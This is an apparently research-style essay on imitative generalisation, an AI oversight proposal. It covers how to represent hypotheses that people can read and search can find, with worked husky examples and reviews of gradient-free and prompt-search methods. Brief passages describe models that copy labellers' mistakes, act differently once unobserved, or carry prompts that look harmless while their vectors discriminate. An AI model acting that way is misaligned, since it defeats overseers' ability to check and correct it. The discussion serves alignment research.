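# Hypotheses that people can read and training can search: the representation problem in imitative generalisation

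## What imitative generalisation asks of a hypothesis

Imitative generalisation is a proposal for supervising AI systems that have learned more about a subject than the people who oversee them. Paul Christiano introduced it in 2020 as "learning the prior". Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, renamed and simplified it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021). In outline, a computer searches for the hypothesis that people would judge most probable given a large body of data. People then assume that hypothesis is true and use it to answer questions the data do not cover, and a model learns to imitate their answers.

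Most of the difficulty in imitative generalisation is in representing the hypothesis. A hypothesis has to hold as much as a large neural network could learn from the same data. People have to be able to read it and judge how plausible it is, and a search has to find it using roughly as much compute as training the network would take. Nobody has found a representation that meets all of these requirements. Barnes described the scheme as more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and she told AXRP (2021), the AI X-risk Research Podcast, that nothing she and Christiano had in mind seemed likely to work as it stood. In June 2026, a commenter on Biddulph and colleagues' *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026) still called the idea promising in theory but underspecified, and knew of no empirical work on it. This is only one commenter's recollection, but it is consistent with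 the rest of the record.

### Why the network's own generalisation is suspect

A neural network computes its outputs using numbers called weights, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. People must supply the right answers for those examples, which they can do when they know the answer, can recognise a good one, or can settle the question by experiment. Barnes expects that this still leaves out part of what a strong model will have learned. That part includes answers to questions an overseer would very much like to ask, such as whether a plan that looks good has serious consequences that only the model can foresee.

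On those questions, the network's behaviour depends on which of the many rules that fit the examples training reached. In probability theory, a prior is the plausibility each hypothesis has before the data come in, and it decides between hypotheses that fit the data equally well. Nobody writes down a prior for a neural network, but its architecture and training procedure make some rules easier to reach than others, which has the same effect. Christiano objects that this is the wrong prior because it has little to do with what a person would find believable.

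Barnes illustrates this with a network that learns to recognise dog breeds. Every husky in the training photographs stands on snow, while some huskies in the new photographs stand on grass. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" fits the training photographs, and so does "a picture with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky". Someone who knows about dogs in general would dismiss the rule about white pixels at once, even if they had never heard of huskies, but nothing in the training gives the network a reason to dismiss it.

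Barnes and Christiano worry less about the snow example than about a network that answers every question as a person would, even where it has the information to do better. Such a rule fits human-supplied answers perfectly. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022), a later exposition of the idea, gives Christiano's argument that this rule may also be simpler, because it involves only things that people can check, whereas accurate answers to the harder questions involve things that they cannot. Barnes pointed out on AXRP that where the labels are wrong, a model that reasons about how they came about will reproduce the labellers' mistakes and so score better than an honest model of the world. A model that reasons about its own training might also behave quite differently once nobody is checking.

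None of this shows that ordinary training produces such models. Barnes claimed only that there is no particular reason to trust the networks' built-in prior, and Christiano was unsure how much trouble it would cause in practice.

### The objective and the training loop

If the labelled dataset, D, were small, a person could study it and use what they learned to answer the new questions, D′. If D′ were very large, the person could answer a random sample, and a network could learn from those answers to imitate how the person would answer the rest. The network would then answer only questions from the same distribution as its training examples. Generalising from D to D′, the step where a network's prior causes errors, would depend on human judgement.

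The plan fails because D may hold billions of examples, which nobody can read. People instead rely on the hypothesis, z, which presents what can be learned from D in a form they can use. Christiano's early example was a few pages of background material containing some models for extrapolating trends, some assumptions, and estimates of various quantities. In his AXRP interview, he compared z to a reference manual that people agree to trust, as though someone benevolent had written it to help them.

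Two human judgements determine how good a given z is. The human prior, Prior(z), is how plausible a person finds z before seeing any of the data. The human likelihood, P(y | x, z), is how probable a person who takes z as true finds the answer y to the question x. *Notes on Learning the Prior* combines them by Bayes's rule. If the answers in D are independent of one another once z is fixed, the probability of z after seeing D is proportional to Prior(z) multiplied by the likelihood of every answer in turn. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and the search looks for the z that makes this sum largest:

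log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), with the sum running over all pairs (x, y) in D.

The best-scoring hypothesis is z\*. A practical advantage of the sum is that no term requires a person to look at more than one example. For each term, a person judges either z by itself or what z implies about one photograph.

It is less clear than the formula suggests that the search should return a single best hypothesis. Barnes told AXRP that the intention was a distribution over hypotheses, so that z could include uncertainty, for instance by giving a range for some quantity instead of a number. *Notes on Learning the Prior* replies that it is hard to see how the procedure, as described so far, would produce anything except a single best estimate. A z that contains ranges and probabilities partly reconciles the two views.

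People cannot supply all the terms of the sum themselves, since the search passes through a great many versions of z and each version meets the whole of D. Barnes therefore has models learn to predict the human judgements, in four steps:

1. People judge how plausible various z's are, and how plausible various answers are given a particular z. One model learns to imitate their judgements of the prior, and another their judgements of the likelihood. Since hardly anyone can report a log probability, people compare pairs and say which of the two is more plausible.
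2. The search adjusts z to raise the sum, using the imitations in place of the people.
3. As z changes, the imitations meet hypotheses unlike those they learned from. The trainers collect fresh judgements about the current z and retrain both models on them, for as long as the search lasts.
4. People receive z\* and use it to answer a sample of questions from D′. A final model learns to imitate those answers, and this is the one that goes into use.

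The likelihood model in this loop is used only to predict what the reader would answer, where the reader is whoever uses z: a person, a person with AI assistance, or a model standing in for either. Training it further on the true labels in D would make its predictions more accurate but ruin the scheme. The network could learn the snow rule in its own weights, where nobody could see it, and the sum would rise whatever z contained. The step to D′ would then depend on the network's prior again. The true labels are therefore used only to select which of the imitated probabilities go into the sum. The search responds by changing z and leaves the imitation as it is, so any fact about huskies that improves the score has to pass through z, where people can see it.

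### The huskies in numbers

As an example with invented figures, let z be a book of instructions for labelling photographs, as in Barnes's account, and compare two books that differ only in whether the entry for huskies describes the animal or the snow. D holds 1,000 photographs. A reader with either book gives each correct label a probability of 0.95, so both books have a log likelihood of 1,000 × ln 0.95, or −51.3 nats. People who know dogs set the log prior at −30 nats for the book that describes the animal and −45 nats for the book that describes the snow.

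| Entry for "husky" | log Prior(z) | log likelihood of D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| large, fluffy, wolf-like dog | −30 | −51.3 | −81.3 |
| white lower half of the picture | −45 | −51.3 | −96.3 |

Both books fit the photographs equally well, so the choice between them depends on their priors. A gap of 15 nats gives odds of about 3.3 million to one in favour of the book that describes a wolf-like dog, and a reader with that book will label a husky on grass correctly.

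The prior easily decides between the two books because they fit the data equally well. If the entry about snow let the reader give the correct label a probability of 0.96 instead of 0.95, the book containing it would gain roughly 0.0105 nats per photograph and overtake the other after a little over 1,430 photographs. In a large dataset, then, a misleading clue with even a slight, steady advantage will outweigh a person's disbelief. A better z avoids this problem. A book that describes the wolf-like dog, and adds that most huskies in this collection stand on snow, could achieve the same gain without misleading anyone about huskies on grass.

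Added detail can raise the log likelihood enough to offset the lower prior of a longer text. Suppose a longer entry, with notes on ears, tail and coat, raises the reader's probability to 0.99. The log likelihood rises to −10.1, a gain of 41.2 nats or 59.5 bits. English prose carries very roughly one bit per character, so if each bit of text lowered the log prior by one bit, the gain would offset about 60 characters, a short sentence. With a billion photographs and the same improvement on each, it would offset some 60 million characters, even for a task as modest as telling dogs apart. That is about ten million words, which would take well over 600 hours to read.

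Converting bits to characters is a simplification, because the length of a claim's wording doesn't determine its plausibility. The two husky entries in the table are 28 and 31 characters long, but their priors differ by 15 nats, or 21.6 bits. People judge an entry by what else they know about animals and photographs, so padding it to twice the length need not make it less credible. The calculation is still a good guide to the trend that more data justify a larger z.

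### What imitation leaves unsolved

Training the final model on a sample of D′ removes the mismatch between the questions in training and the questions in use, but the ordinary weaknesses of neural networks remain. Good performance on a sample bounds the average quality of the answers but gives little information about very rare ones. On AXRP, Christiano gave the example of a system that works well except on one decision in every quadrillion, when it tries to kill people. No sample of realistic size would include that decision. He also accepted that an image classifier built this way would remain open to adversarial inputs, pictures altered very slightly to fool it, because the classifier is still only a network's approximation of human judgement.

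*Notes on Learning the Prior* challenges the assumption that questions in training and questions in use come from "the same pool". Questions in use arrive later, and a capable model might be able to tell the difference, or to tell that nobody can modify it any longer. A model with aims of its own could imitate people faithfully until it detected either. The scheme gives a model an incentive to generalise as people do but doesn't guarantee that it will. The models also have to be good enough at imitating people, and Barnes notes that with weaker ones the result will reflect a mixture of human and machine limitations.

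The hypothesis z gives the overseers a standard of correctness, so they can at least recognise a failure when they find one. Without it, they cannot tell good answers from bad ones on the hard questions, even on average, and they have nothing to check answers against when they search for rare failures.

### Readers with help

Sixty million characters are too many for one person to read before each judgement, and Christiano and Barnes both assume that the reader will have help. One form is amplification, which splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of a model, and trains the model to imitate the whole process. Another is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers before a human judge, who needs to check only small parts of the argument. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Their abstract,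 reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, describes training models by having them play a zero-sum game against themselves. A debate about a huge z could focus on the one passage that makes the whole less credible, or on the few lines relevant to the photograph being judged.

These methods and z depend on each other. In the interview with AXRP, Barnes imagined two debaters who disagree about a physics problem. One would solve it using conservation of energy, the other by adding up forces, and each can argue only that its approach has worked better on past problems. To settle the dispute, the judge would have to go back through the training data, and do so again for the next dispute of this kind. A z found in one pass over the data would already include which approach works better, and either debater could cite it. Amplification has a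 similar gap. Christiano told AXRP that the question of the Eiffel Tower's height does not break down into simpler and simpler questions. Someone has to go and look, and training stores many such facts in a network's weights.

### The three demands

z has to hold enough. The yardstick is a network trained on D in the usual way, because Christiano wants the scheme to be competitive, meaning close enough to ordinary training in cost and performance that developers would not lose much by adopting it. z need not reproduce D itself. It has to contain whatever the network would have extracted from D.

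z has to be readable, and this covers two abilities that may come apart. The reader must be able to answer questions with z, and must also be able to judge how plausible z is. *Notes on Learning the Prior* considers the judgement of plausibility much the harder. To label one photograph, a reader needs only the passages about dogs that look like the one in it, and a good index or a helpful model could find them. Prior(z) is a verdict on the entire object, from people who can take in only a small part of it at a time. Even full access to an accurate z may be of little use. Christiano described to AXRP a network that simulates the world atom by atom. A person who had the simulation could say where the atoms are and would still not know where the people are.

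Finally, finding a good z has to take only about as much computation as training an ordinary network on the same data. Network training follows a gradient, the direction in which a small change to every adjustable number improves the score fastest. Text has no gradient, because a word cannot change by a small amount. Barnes suggests that people could propose revisions to z and that a model could learn to imitate their proposals. This would guide the search, but whether it would reduce the computation enough is an open question.

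Dropping any one of these demands makes the problem easy. With unlimited computation and human time, one could go through every possible text, hold debates about its prior and its likelihood for every example, and keep the best. Barnes described roughly this procedure on AXRP as the version that would do the right thing but is completely impractical. There are about 10^86 possible texts of just 60 characters, using only lower-case letters and spaces.

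If z could hold less knowledge than a network does, a short handbook would be enough. People could write one after looking through some of the data, and others could read it in an afternoon and say whether they believed it. But it would perform much worse than a network wherever the knowledge is hard to put into words. Barnes told AXRP that for AlphaFold, the network that predicts the shapes of proteins, a text containing everything it has learned would be hopelessly inefficient to search for, and the person reading it would have no idea what was going on. Christiano told AXRP that, in general, "you're completely screwed if that manual is in text." He had at first hoped to keep a very long text in a compact code that a model unpacks on request, while Barnes suggested a network with written labels on its parts.

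If z did not have to be readable, no new representation would be needed, because z could be a trained network or a one-line instruction to copy that network's output. Such a z would hold everything the network learned and be as easy to find as the network is to train, since gradient descent can optimise the weights. The instruction would also do very well on D, where a reader who followed it would get nearly every answer right. On D′, however, the reader would be back to trusting the network's own generalisation. Barnes concluded in her AXRP interview that the human prior has to penalise "just believe this network" heavily enough that a z which reveals some of the network's structure will beat one that does not. She thought this was doable in principle but found it very confusing how to represent z so that the search could find such an alternative.

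## Knowledge stored in the weights of a neural network

Trained weights are the benchmark for any other form of z, both in the knowledge they hold and in the compute needed to find them. Backpropagation finds them efficiently, but it has no direct counterpart for text.

### The price of a gradient

To improve a network, a training program must calculate how a small change in each weight affects the score. It could do this by changing one weight at a time and running the network again after each change. A network with 13 billion weights would then need 13 billion runs before the first improvement.

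Backpropagation gets the same information from one run forwards and one backwards. On the way forward, the program stores the output of every layer. It then starts from the score and uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how the score depends on the last layer's outputs, then on the weights that produced them, then on the outputs of the layer before. Each multiplication on the way forward leads to about two on the way back, so the whole gradient takes roughly as much computation as three forward passes, whether the network has a thousand weights or a trillion. Memory use increases more than computation does, because of all the stored values. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, measured memory use of up to 12 times what is needed just to run a model.

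A gradient also lets the program adjust all 13 billion weights at once, because the combined effect of many very small changes is close to the sum of their separate effects.

Now let z be a text of 100 tokens, about one paragraph, where tokens are the words and word fragments that language models process. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 such texts. Changing a single token produces about 5 million neighbours, and a search that relies on scores has to try the reader on each of them to find the best. The effects of the changes also don't add up. Replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and replacing a second can restore it, so the search may have to consider pairs of changes, of which there are about 12 trillion. The vectors that represent words inside a language model do have a gradient, but a step along it rarely ends at the vector for another word.

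### Searching weights by score alone

If gradients account for the whole difference, a search that uses only scores should fail on large networks too. Malladi and colleagues tested this with MeZO. At each step, MeZO picks a random direction, shifts the weights slightly along it, and measures the error. It does the same in the opposite direction, then moves the weights towards whichever side had the lower error, by an amount proportional to the difference in error. Each step takes two forward passes and no backpropagation.

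In theory, training along random directions should be extremely slow. In a model with d weights, almost all of the movement in a random direction is irrelevant to the task. Steps must be about d times smaller to keep that movement from doing damage, so training should take about d times as many steps. But on OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion weights, MeZO ran for 20,000 steps, only 32 times the 625 used for ordinary fine-tuning. The best MeZO variant came within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks.

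*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) went further with evolution strategies, which score a whole population of altered networks before each update. It used a population of only 30, whereas earlier work used 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million weights. Each update averages the 30 random changes, weighting each by how far its score lies above or below the population's mean. The task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The accuracy of a model with 7 billion weights rose from 31.2% to 66.8%. The better of two standard reinforcement learning methods reached 55.1% with the same number of evaluations.

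The comparison is weaker evidence against gradient-based training than it looks. Reinforcement learning uses backpropagation, but on this task it also gets feedback only on whether a finished answer was right, and it has to estimate a gradient from that. Ordinary training on D is easier because every example has a label, so the gradient can be computed directly.

The population can also be smaller than 30. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, got improvements with a population of two on models of up to 7 billion weights, after they stopped rescaling the scores within each population. Results also depend on how much information each score carries. When Malladi and colleagues had MeZO maximise plain accuracy on a question-classification task, the model reached 68.6%, compared with 94.3% when the score was the log probability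 of the right answer. The score in imitative generalisation is a sum of log probabilities, so it is the more favourable kind.

### What the starting point contributes

All of these models had already gone through pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from general text by gradient descent. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small language model from scratch using scores alone, with populations ranging from 2 to 1,048,576. The smallest populations did much worse, and Sarkar and colleagues concluded that two-point methods like MeZO are unsuitable for pretraining. With the largest population, the model needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of new text, slightly better than the 3.58 of a different kind of network trained by backpropagation. Both figures are far above the roughly one bit per character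 that English prose carries, so the experiment is no evidence that scores alone could produce a capable model.

Malladi and colleagues explain the advantage of a pretrained start by the shape of the error around it. If the error curves appreciably in only a few directions, movement in the others does no harm, and the slowdown depends on the number of sharply curved directions, not the number of weights. They assumed the error has this shape because measuring it takes too much computation for large models. They also found that MeZO worked only with prompts that made the new task resemble pretraining.

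*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer et al., 2026) provides more direct evidence. While a 7-billion-weight model was being trained on small Sudoku puzzles, all 30 altered networks did worse than the original for long stretches, yet the original kept improving. Any random change of that size did some damage, but changes that pointed in a good direction did less, and this difference was enough to guide training. Averaging N changes preserves the useful movement and shrinks the irrelevant movement, but the irrelevant movement is still √(d/N) times as large as the useful one, where d is the number of weights. With d at 7 billion and N at 30, the model moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for each unit in a useful one, apparently without getting worse.

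A bolder explanation is that many better networks have weights close to those of a pretrained one. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to the weights of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that the share of changes that improved performance grew with model size. They also tested a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. Before training, random changes to its weights had almost no effect on its predictions. Once it had been trained on several kinds of curve, similar noise produced a wide variety of continuations, some very good. They then built a method that tries up to 5,000 random changes, keeps the 50 best resulting models and decides each answer by a vote among them.

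The success of that method is weak evidence for better networks nearby. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the weights unchanged and gave each voter a fixed random preference for some tokens over others. This raised accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for random changes to the weights with the same number of trials. Much of the gain evidently comes from varied answers, selection and voting. Some single networks seem to improve without a vote. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a search through 300 random changes per model, with the best 20 retested on new school mathematics problems. The search found improvements that persisted on the new problems in 12 of 18 models, but on average only a fifth of the selected changes did so.

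Even where score-only search succeeds, it can transfer very little information from the data into the weights. Malladi and colleagues note that the complete fine-tuning of a 66-billion-weight model fits into less than 0.1 megabytes. It can be rebuilt from the seed of the random number generator, which recreates all the directions, and 20,000 two-byte numbers, one for each step. Everything the data contributed is therefore in those numbers, which hold at most 320,000 bits, about as much as a 53,000-word book at one bit per character. That may be enough to adapt a model whose weights already contain knowledge of the subject, but z is supposed to hold what a network would learn from billions of examples.

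The same limit applies to a search for text. A good first draft would help, as pretraining does for weights, but scoring a draft still gives only one number, while a gradient gives one for every weight. To put a lot of new knowledge into z, a search needs either gradients or a way to use the data to propose changes.

### Why nobody can read the result

Each unit in a network's layer computes one number from the numbers in the layer before. A feature of the input, such as snow or a curled tail, is usually spread over many units, and each unit takes part in many features, so a reader can't list what the network detects by going through the units one at a time. When a layer represents more features than it has units, researchers call this superposition.

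A layer with two units shows how this can work. Suppose it has to represent five features: bicycle, snow, teapot, lighthouse and piano. The values of the two units are the coordinates of a point in a plane, and the network can give each feature its own direction, spaced 72 degrees apart in the order listed. The next layer measures how far the point lies along each direction and counts a feature as present if the result exceeds 0.5. A picture containing only snow gives 1 for snow, 0.31 for its neighbours, bicycle and teapot, and −0.81 for the other two, so the network correctly counts only snow as present.

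A picture with a bicycle and a teapot gives 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for snow, so the network wrongly detects only snow. But if each object appears independently in one picture in a thousand, that pair appears in one in a million, so the mistake adds almost nothing to the training loss. With thousands of units, a network can fit far more directions that barely interfere with one another.

The first of the two units responds strongly to bicycles, weakly to snow and pianos, and negatively to teapots and lighthouses. There is no unit for snow, and no single weight that a reader could call true or false. A weight of 0.03 between two units has an effect only in combination with other weights. Swapping two units, along with all their connections, gives a different list of numbers that computes exactly the same function.

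Comparing a network before and after training is no easier. In the Sudoku experiment, nearly all the changes in the weights were irrelevant to the improvement. Interpretability research has recovered many features from trained networks, but not in a form that lets people judge how plausible a whole network is. To assign Prior(z), they would have to rely on the network's behaviour, which they cannot check on the hardest questions.

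### How long the text would be

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to estimate how long a neural network's weights would be if someone could translate them into prose. The researchers trained small language models on sequences of random tokens, which have no pattern to learn and can be predicted only by memorising them. The amount memorised is how much shorter the data's shortest code becomes when the model is available. As the datasets grew, this amount levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

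At that rate, a network with a trillion weights can store 3.6 trillion bits. At one bit per character and six characters per word, this is 600 billion words, or six million books of 100,000 words each. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would take 20,000 years to read them.

The rate is uncertain. The models in Morris and colleagues' table of capacities have at most 6.9 million weights, so applying the rate to a trillion weights means extrapolating by a factor of about 145,000. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies the same kind of test to other small networks and finds about 0.8 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites work by Allen-Zhu and Li that found about 2 bits per weight for invented facts.

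| Measurement | Bits per weight | Text for a trillion weights | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random data, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.8 | 130 billion words | 4,400 years |
| Invented facts, Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 330 billion words | 11,000 years |
| Random data, Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 600 billion words | 20,000 years |

The largest figure is best taken as an upper bound on the information z would need, because it measures how much random data a model can store. Random data has to be stored item by item, but regular data takes less space because one rule can cover any number of cases. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise specific details until their capacity is full, then begin to replace them with general patterns. Some details of individual training examples will remain, and these are of no use for D′.

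A text that people could follow might be longer than this estimate, because one bit per character assumes that prose is an efficient code for whatever the network knows. That assumption is reasonable for the dates of battles, but much less so for how a husky's face differs from a malamute's or for what AlphaFold has learned about proteins. Descriptions of the latter kind could take far more characters than they contain bits of information. Even if the true figure were a thousand times smaller than the largest in the table, the text would take one person 20 years to read, and the search would have to re-evaluate its plausibility after every revision.

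### Simple is not the same as plausible

If people can't judge the weights, they depend on the preferences built into the network. Researchers do know something about these. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, studied networks whose inputs and outputs are all zeros and ones. One can give such a network random weights, see which function it computes, and repeat this many times. The frequency of each function is its prior probability, P(f), before any training. Mingard found that it obeys an approximate ceiling,

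P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f)),

where K(f) is the complexity of the function, roughly the length in bits of its shortest description. When a is 1, each additional bit of complexity halves the ceiling. A function that takes 20 bits to describe can have a probability of up to about one in a million, while for one that takes 100 bits the ceiling is around 10^−30.

The value of a depends on how widely the initial weights vary. Greater variation can push it below 1, and such networks generalise poorly. The number of functions roughly doubles with each bit of complexity, so complicated functions can dominate if the ceiling falls by less than half with each bit. Mingard also found that weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small, strengthens the preference for simple functions. The thesis reports that the predictions also hold for networks trained with standard methods, though a table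 of zeros and ones is far simpler than a language model.

This bias helps to explain why networks generalise at all, since a network with no preference among the functions that fit its data could only guess about new cases. It often matches human judgement, because people also distrust needlessly complicated explanations. But a claim's length doesn't determine how plausible it is, as the two husky entries showed. "Every dog is a husky" is very short but plainly false, while people accept a list of the world's capital cities even though hardly any rule would shorten it.

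Simplicity also depends on the language of the description. "A large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" is a short description only because the reader already knows what dogs and wolves look like. Written as a calculation on pixels, it would be far longer than a rule that detects snow by counting white pixels in the lower half of the picture, so a preference for short calculations would favour the snow rule. Pretraining narrows the gap by giving a network something like the concept of a dog. But as a network learns more about people, the rule that Christiano and Barnes worry about most, which is to answer as a person would, may become simpler too. Adjusting the initial weights or the weight decay changes how strongly a network is biased towards simple functions, but doesn't supply the reasons a person would have for finding one of those functions believable.

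## Text found by following a gradient

In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes objects to searching over text because "we don't have a gradient". That is true of the words themselves, but a language model does have a gradient with respect to the vectors that represent them. The model first looks up each token in a table that holds one vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, for every token in its vocabulary. The rest of its computation operates on those vectors, and small changes in them produce small changes in the output. So if the imitations of the human prior and human likelihood are language models, backpropagation can compute how to change every vector in z to raise the score. But a small change to the vector for "wolf" produces a vector that matches no token in the table.

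The gradient can still suggest which word to try next, as *ADAPT* (2026) explains. Looking up a token is equivalent to multiplying the table by a list with a one in that token's position and zeros everywhere else, and unlike a lookup, a multiplication has a gradient. For each token in the vocabulary, that gradient estimates how the score would change if the token replaced the current one. For a z of 100 tokens, one backward pass therefore gives estimates for all 5 million single-token changes. Greedy coordinate gradient, a widely used search method, picks replacements at random from the most promising ones, runs the model on each, and keeps the best. It has to run the model because the estimates assume that the score changes in a straight line from one word to another.

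### Keeping the vectors

The simplest way round the problem is to do without words. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021), Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant placed a short sequence of free vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of a model's input and trained only those vectors by gradient descent. According to a survey, *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), soft prompts become comparable with full fine-tuning only in models of about 10 billion weights. In an 11-billion-weight model, 5 vectors performed as well as 150 on a standard set of language tasks. As with MeZO, so little new information can be enough because the model's fixed weights already contain most of the knowledge.

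Using soft prompts as z also breaks the training loop, because nobody can tell how plausible a list of vectors is or what answer it implies.

Rounding each trained vector to the nearest word gives some hints about its content. Lester and colleagues found that the five words nearest to a vector usually had related meanings. For vectors trained on yes/no questions, about a fifth of which were on nature and science, the nearest words often included "science" and "technology". However, the full sequences of nearest words made little sense. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* that a model given the rounded words loses all the improvement the vectors had produced.

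### Vectors that solve one task and spell another

Even if the rounded words formed a clear sentence, it might be unrelated to what the vectors do. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested this by choosing the sentence in advance. They used GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million weights, on five text-classification tasks. They chose 62 texts unrelated to these tasks, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large collection of text. For each pairing of task and text, they trained the text's vectors to do the task, with a penalty for moving away from their starting point. They compared the result with a soft prompt of the same length trained without the penalty.

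| Task | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Overlap with the chosen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer sought | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

The overlap is an F1 score, which combines the share of the rounded words that appear in the chosen text with the share of the chosen text's words that appear in the rounded text. One prompt that sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy rounded exactly to an instruction to draw a conclusion from two given facts. Others rounded to a line of computer code. The vectors did no better when Khashabi and colleagues used correct descriptions of the tasks as the chosen texts. The average relative loss of accuracy was about 1.5% in both cases.

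This is possible because every point in a whole region of the space rounds to the same nearest token. The vectors enter the model before its first layer, so all the later layers can amplify small differences within a region. Texts of only four tokens were too short, and the overlap fell below 60%. The effect was stronger in larger models. On the two-class film reviews, the relative loss fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest.

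A high score is therefore no evidence that the vectors mean the same thing as the words nearest to them. Khashabi and colleagues warn that a developer could present a prompt for ranking job applicants as the harmless text its vectors round to, while the vectors themselves discriminate against a minority. The result also casts doubt on a claim in *EmbedGrad* (2025). *EmbedGrad* refines the vectors of a readable prompt by gradient descent and describes the refined prompt as still interpretable because it stays anchored to the original meaning. But the vectors in the waywardness experiment also started at a readable text and stayed close to it.

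Khashabi and colleagues measured what the vectors could do, but not how well GPT-2 would classify with the best possible English instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that readable text must score worse than vectors. They also pushed the vectors towards unrelated texts on purpose, which proves that misleading solutions exist but is little evidence of how often ordinary training finds them.

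They also argue that a search which rewards useful vectors and fluent rounded text can end in a degenerate solution, where the text is fluent but irrelevant to the task. This argument depends on scoring the vectors for usefulness and the words for fluency. If the search calculates both terms from the words, its score applies to the text that people will see.

### Rounding at every step

In *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) measure a prompt's usefulness after rounding its vectors to the nearest words. Earlier methods moved the vectors along the gradient and rounded them after every step, which can leave the search stuck if the words are far apart. Suppose "dog" lies at 0 on a line and "wolf" at 1, and the gradient at "dog" gives a step of 0.1 towards "wolf". Rounding returns the search to 0 every time. Wen and colleagues' method, PEZ, calculates the gradient at the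 rounded word but adds each step to a stored unrounded position, which reaches 0.6 after six steps and rounds to "wolf".

On two-class film reviews, GPT-2 Large's accuracy was 80.8% without a learned prompt, 88.1% with PEZ's text and 93.4% with a soft prompt. On news topics, with four training examples per class, the figures were 58.3%, 74.2% and 79.9%. Restricting the prompt to words lowered accuracy by five to six percentage points compared with a soft prompt. The text also worked in other models, whereas soft prompts generally can't because each model has its own vectors. A prompt found with GPT-2 Large raised the accuracy of a different model with 6.7 billion weights from 58.7% to 72.4%.

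PEZ doesn't always work. Patel and colleagues tried it with a small model on yes/no questions and got 38%, no better than without a prompt, while a soft prompt reached 62%.

The text that PEZ finds is also mostly unreadable. Prompts for images mixed useful words such as "milkyway" and "campfire" with fragments that are not words. For the classification tasks, Wen and colleagues added a small penalty for improbable word sequences, but they acknowledge that neither their method nor the earlier ones produced coherent English. The score applies to the words themselves, but it measures how well they work as input to a language model, which responds to patterns in text that mean nothing to a person.

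### Fitting vectors, then writing phrases

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, use vectors as a guide for a language model that writes the text. Their hypotheses consist of short phrases, such as "discusses the U.S. Election", each of which is either true or false of a given text. With φₖ(x) equal to 1 if phrase k is true of text x and 0 otherwise, and a weight wₖ for each phrase, the basic model is

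p(x | φ, w) ∝ exp(Σ wₖ φₖ(x)).

They build three kinds of statistical model from this. A clustering model assigns each text to one phrase. A time-series model lets the weights change gradually over time, so the phrases describe what becomes more or less common. A classification model predicts a label from a weighted sum of the true-or-false answers.

The weights are easy to fit, but the phrases have no gradient. Zhong and colleagues therefore replace φₖ(x) with vₖ · eₓ, where eₓ is a vector that a separate network computes for the text and vₖ is a free vector. This substitution is a continuous relaxation, and the algorithm moves between the relaxed vectors and actual phrases:

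1. It sets each vₖ to the vector of a randomly chosen text, then alternates between fitting the weights and improving the vectors by gradient descent.
2. For each vₖ, it sorts a sample of texts by how well they match the vector. A language model sees the sorted list and suggests phrases that are more likely to be true of the texts near the top. The algorithm ranks the suggestions by how closely their true-or-false answers correlate with the match, and adopts the first.
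3. It finds the phrase that contributes least to the fit, refits a vector in its place, and collects new suggestions. This time it adopts whichever of the top five fits the data best. In the main experiments it repeated this step ten times.

This example shows one cycle with six captions, each assigned an invented vector of two numbers. The task is to use a single phrase to predict which photographs show huskies.

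| Caption | Husky? | Vector | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| wolf-like dog pulling a sled through snow | yes | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.99 |
| large wolf-like dog howling in the snow | yes | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.98 |
| fluffy wolf-like dog in a snowdrift | yes | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.90 |
| terrier chasing a ball in the snow | no | (−0.28, 0.96) | 0.20 |
| greyhound on a racetrack | no | (−0.60, −0.80) | −0.90 |
| dachshund asleep on a sofa | no | (−0.80, −0.60) | −0.99 |

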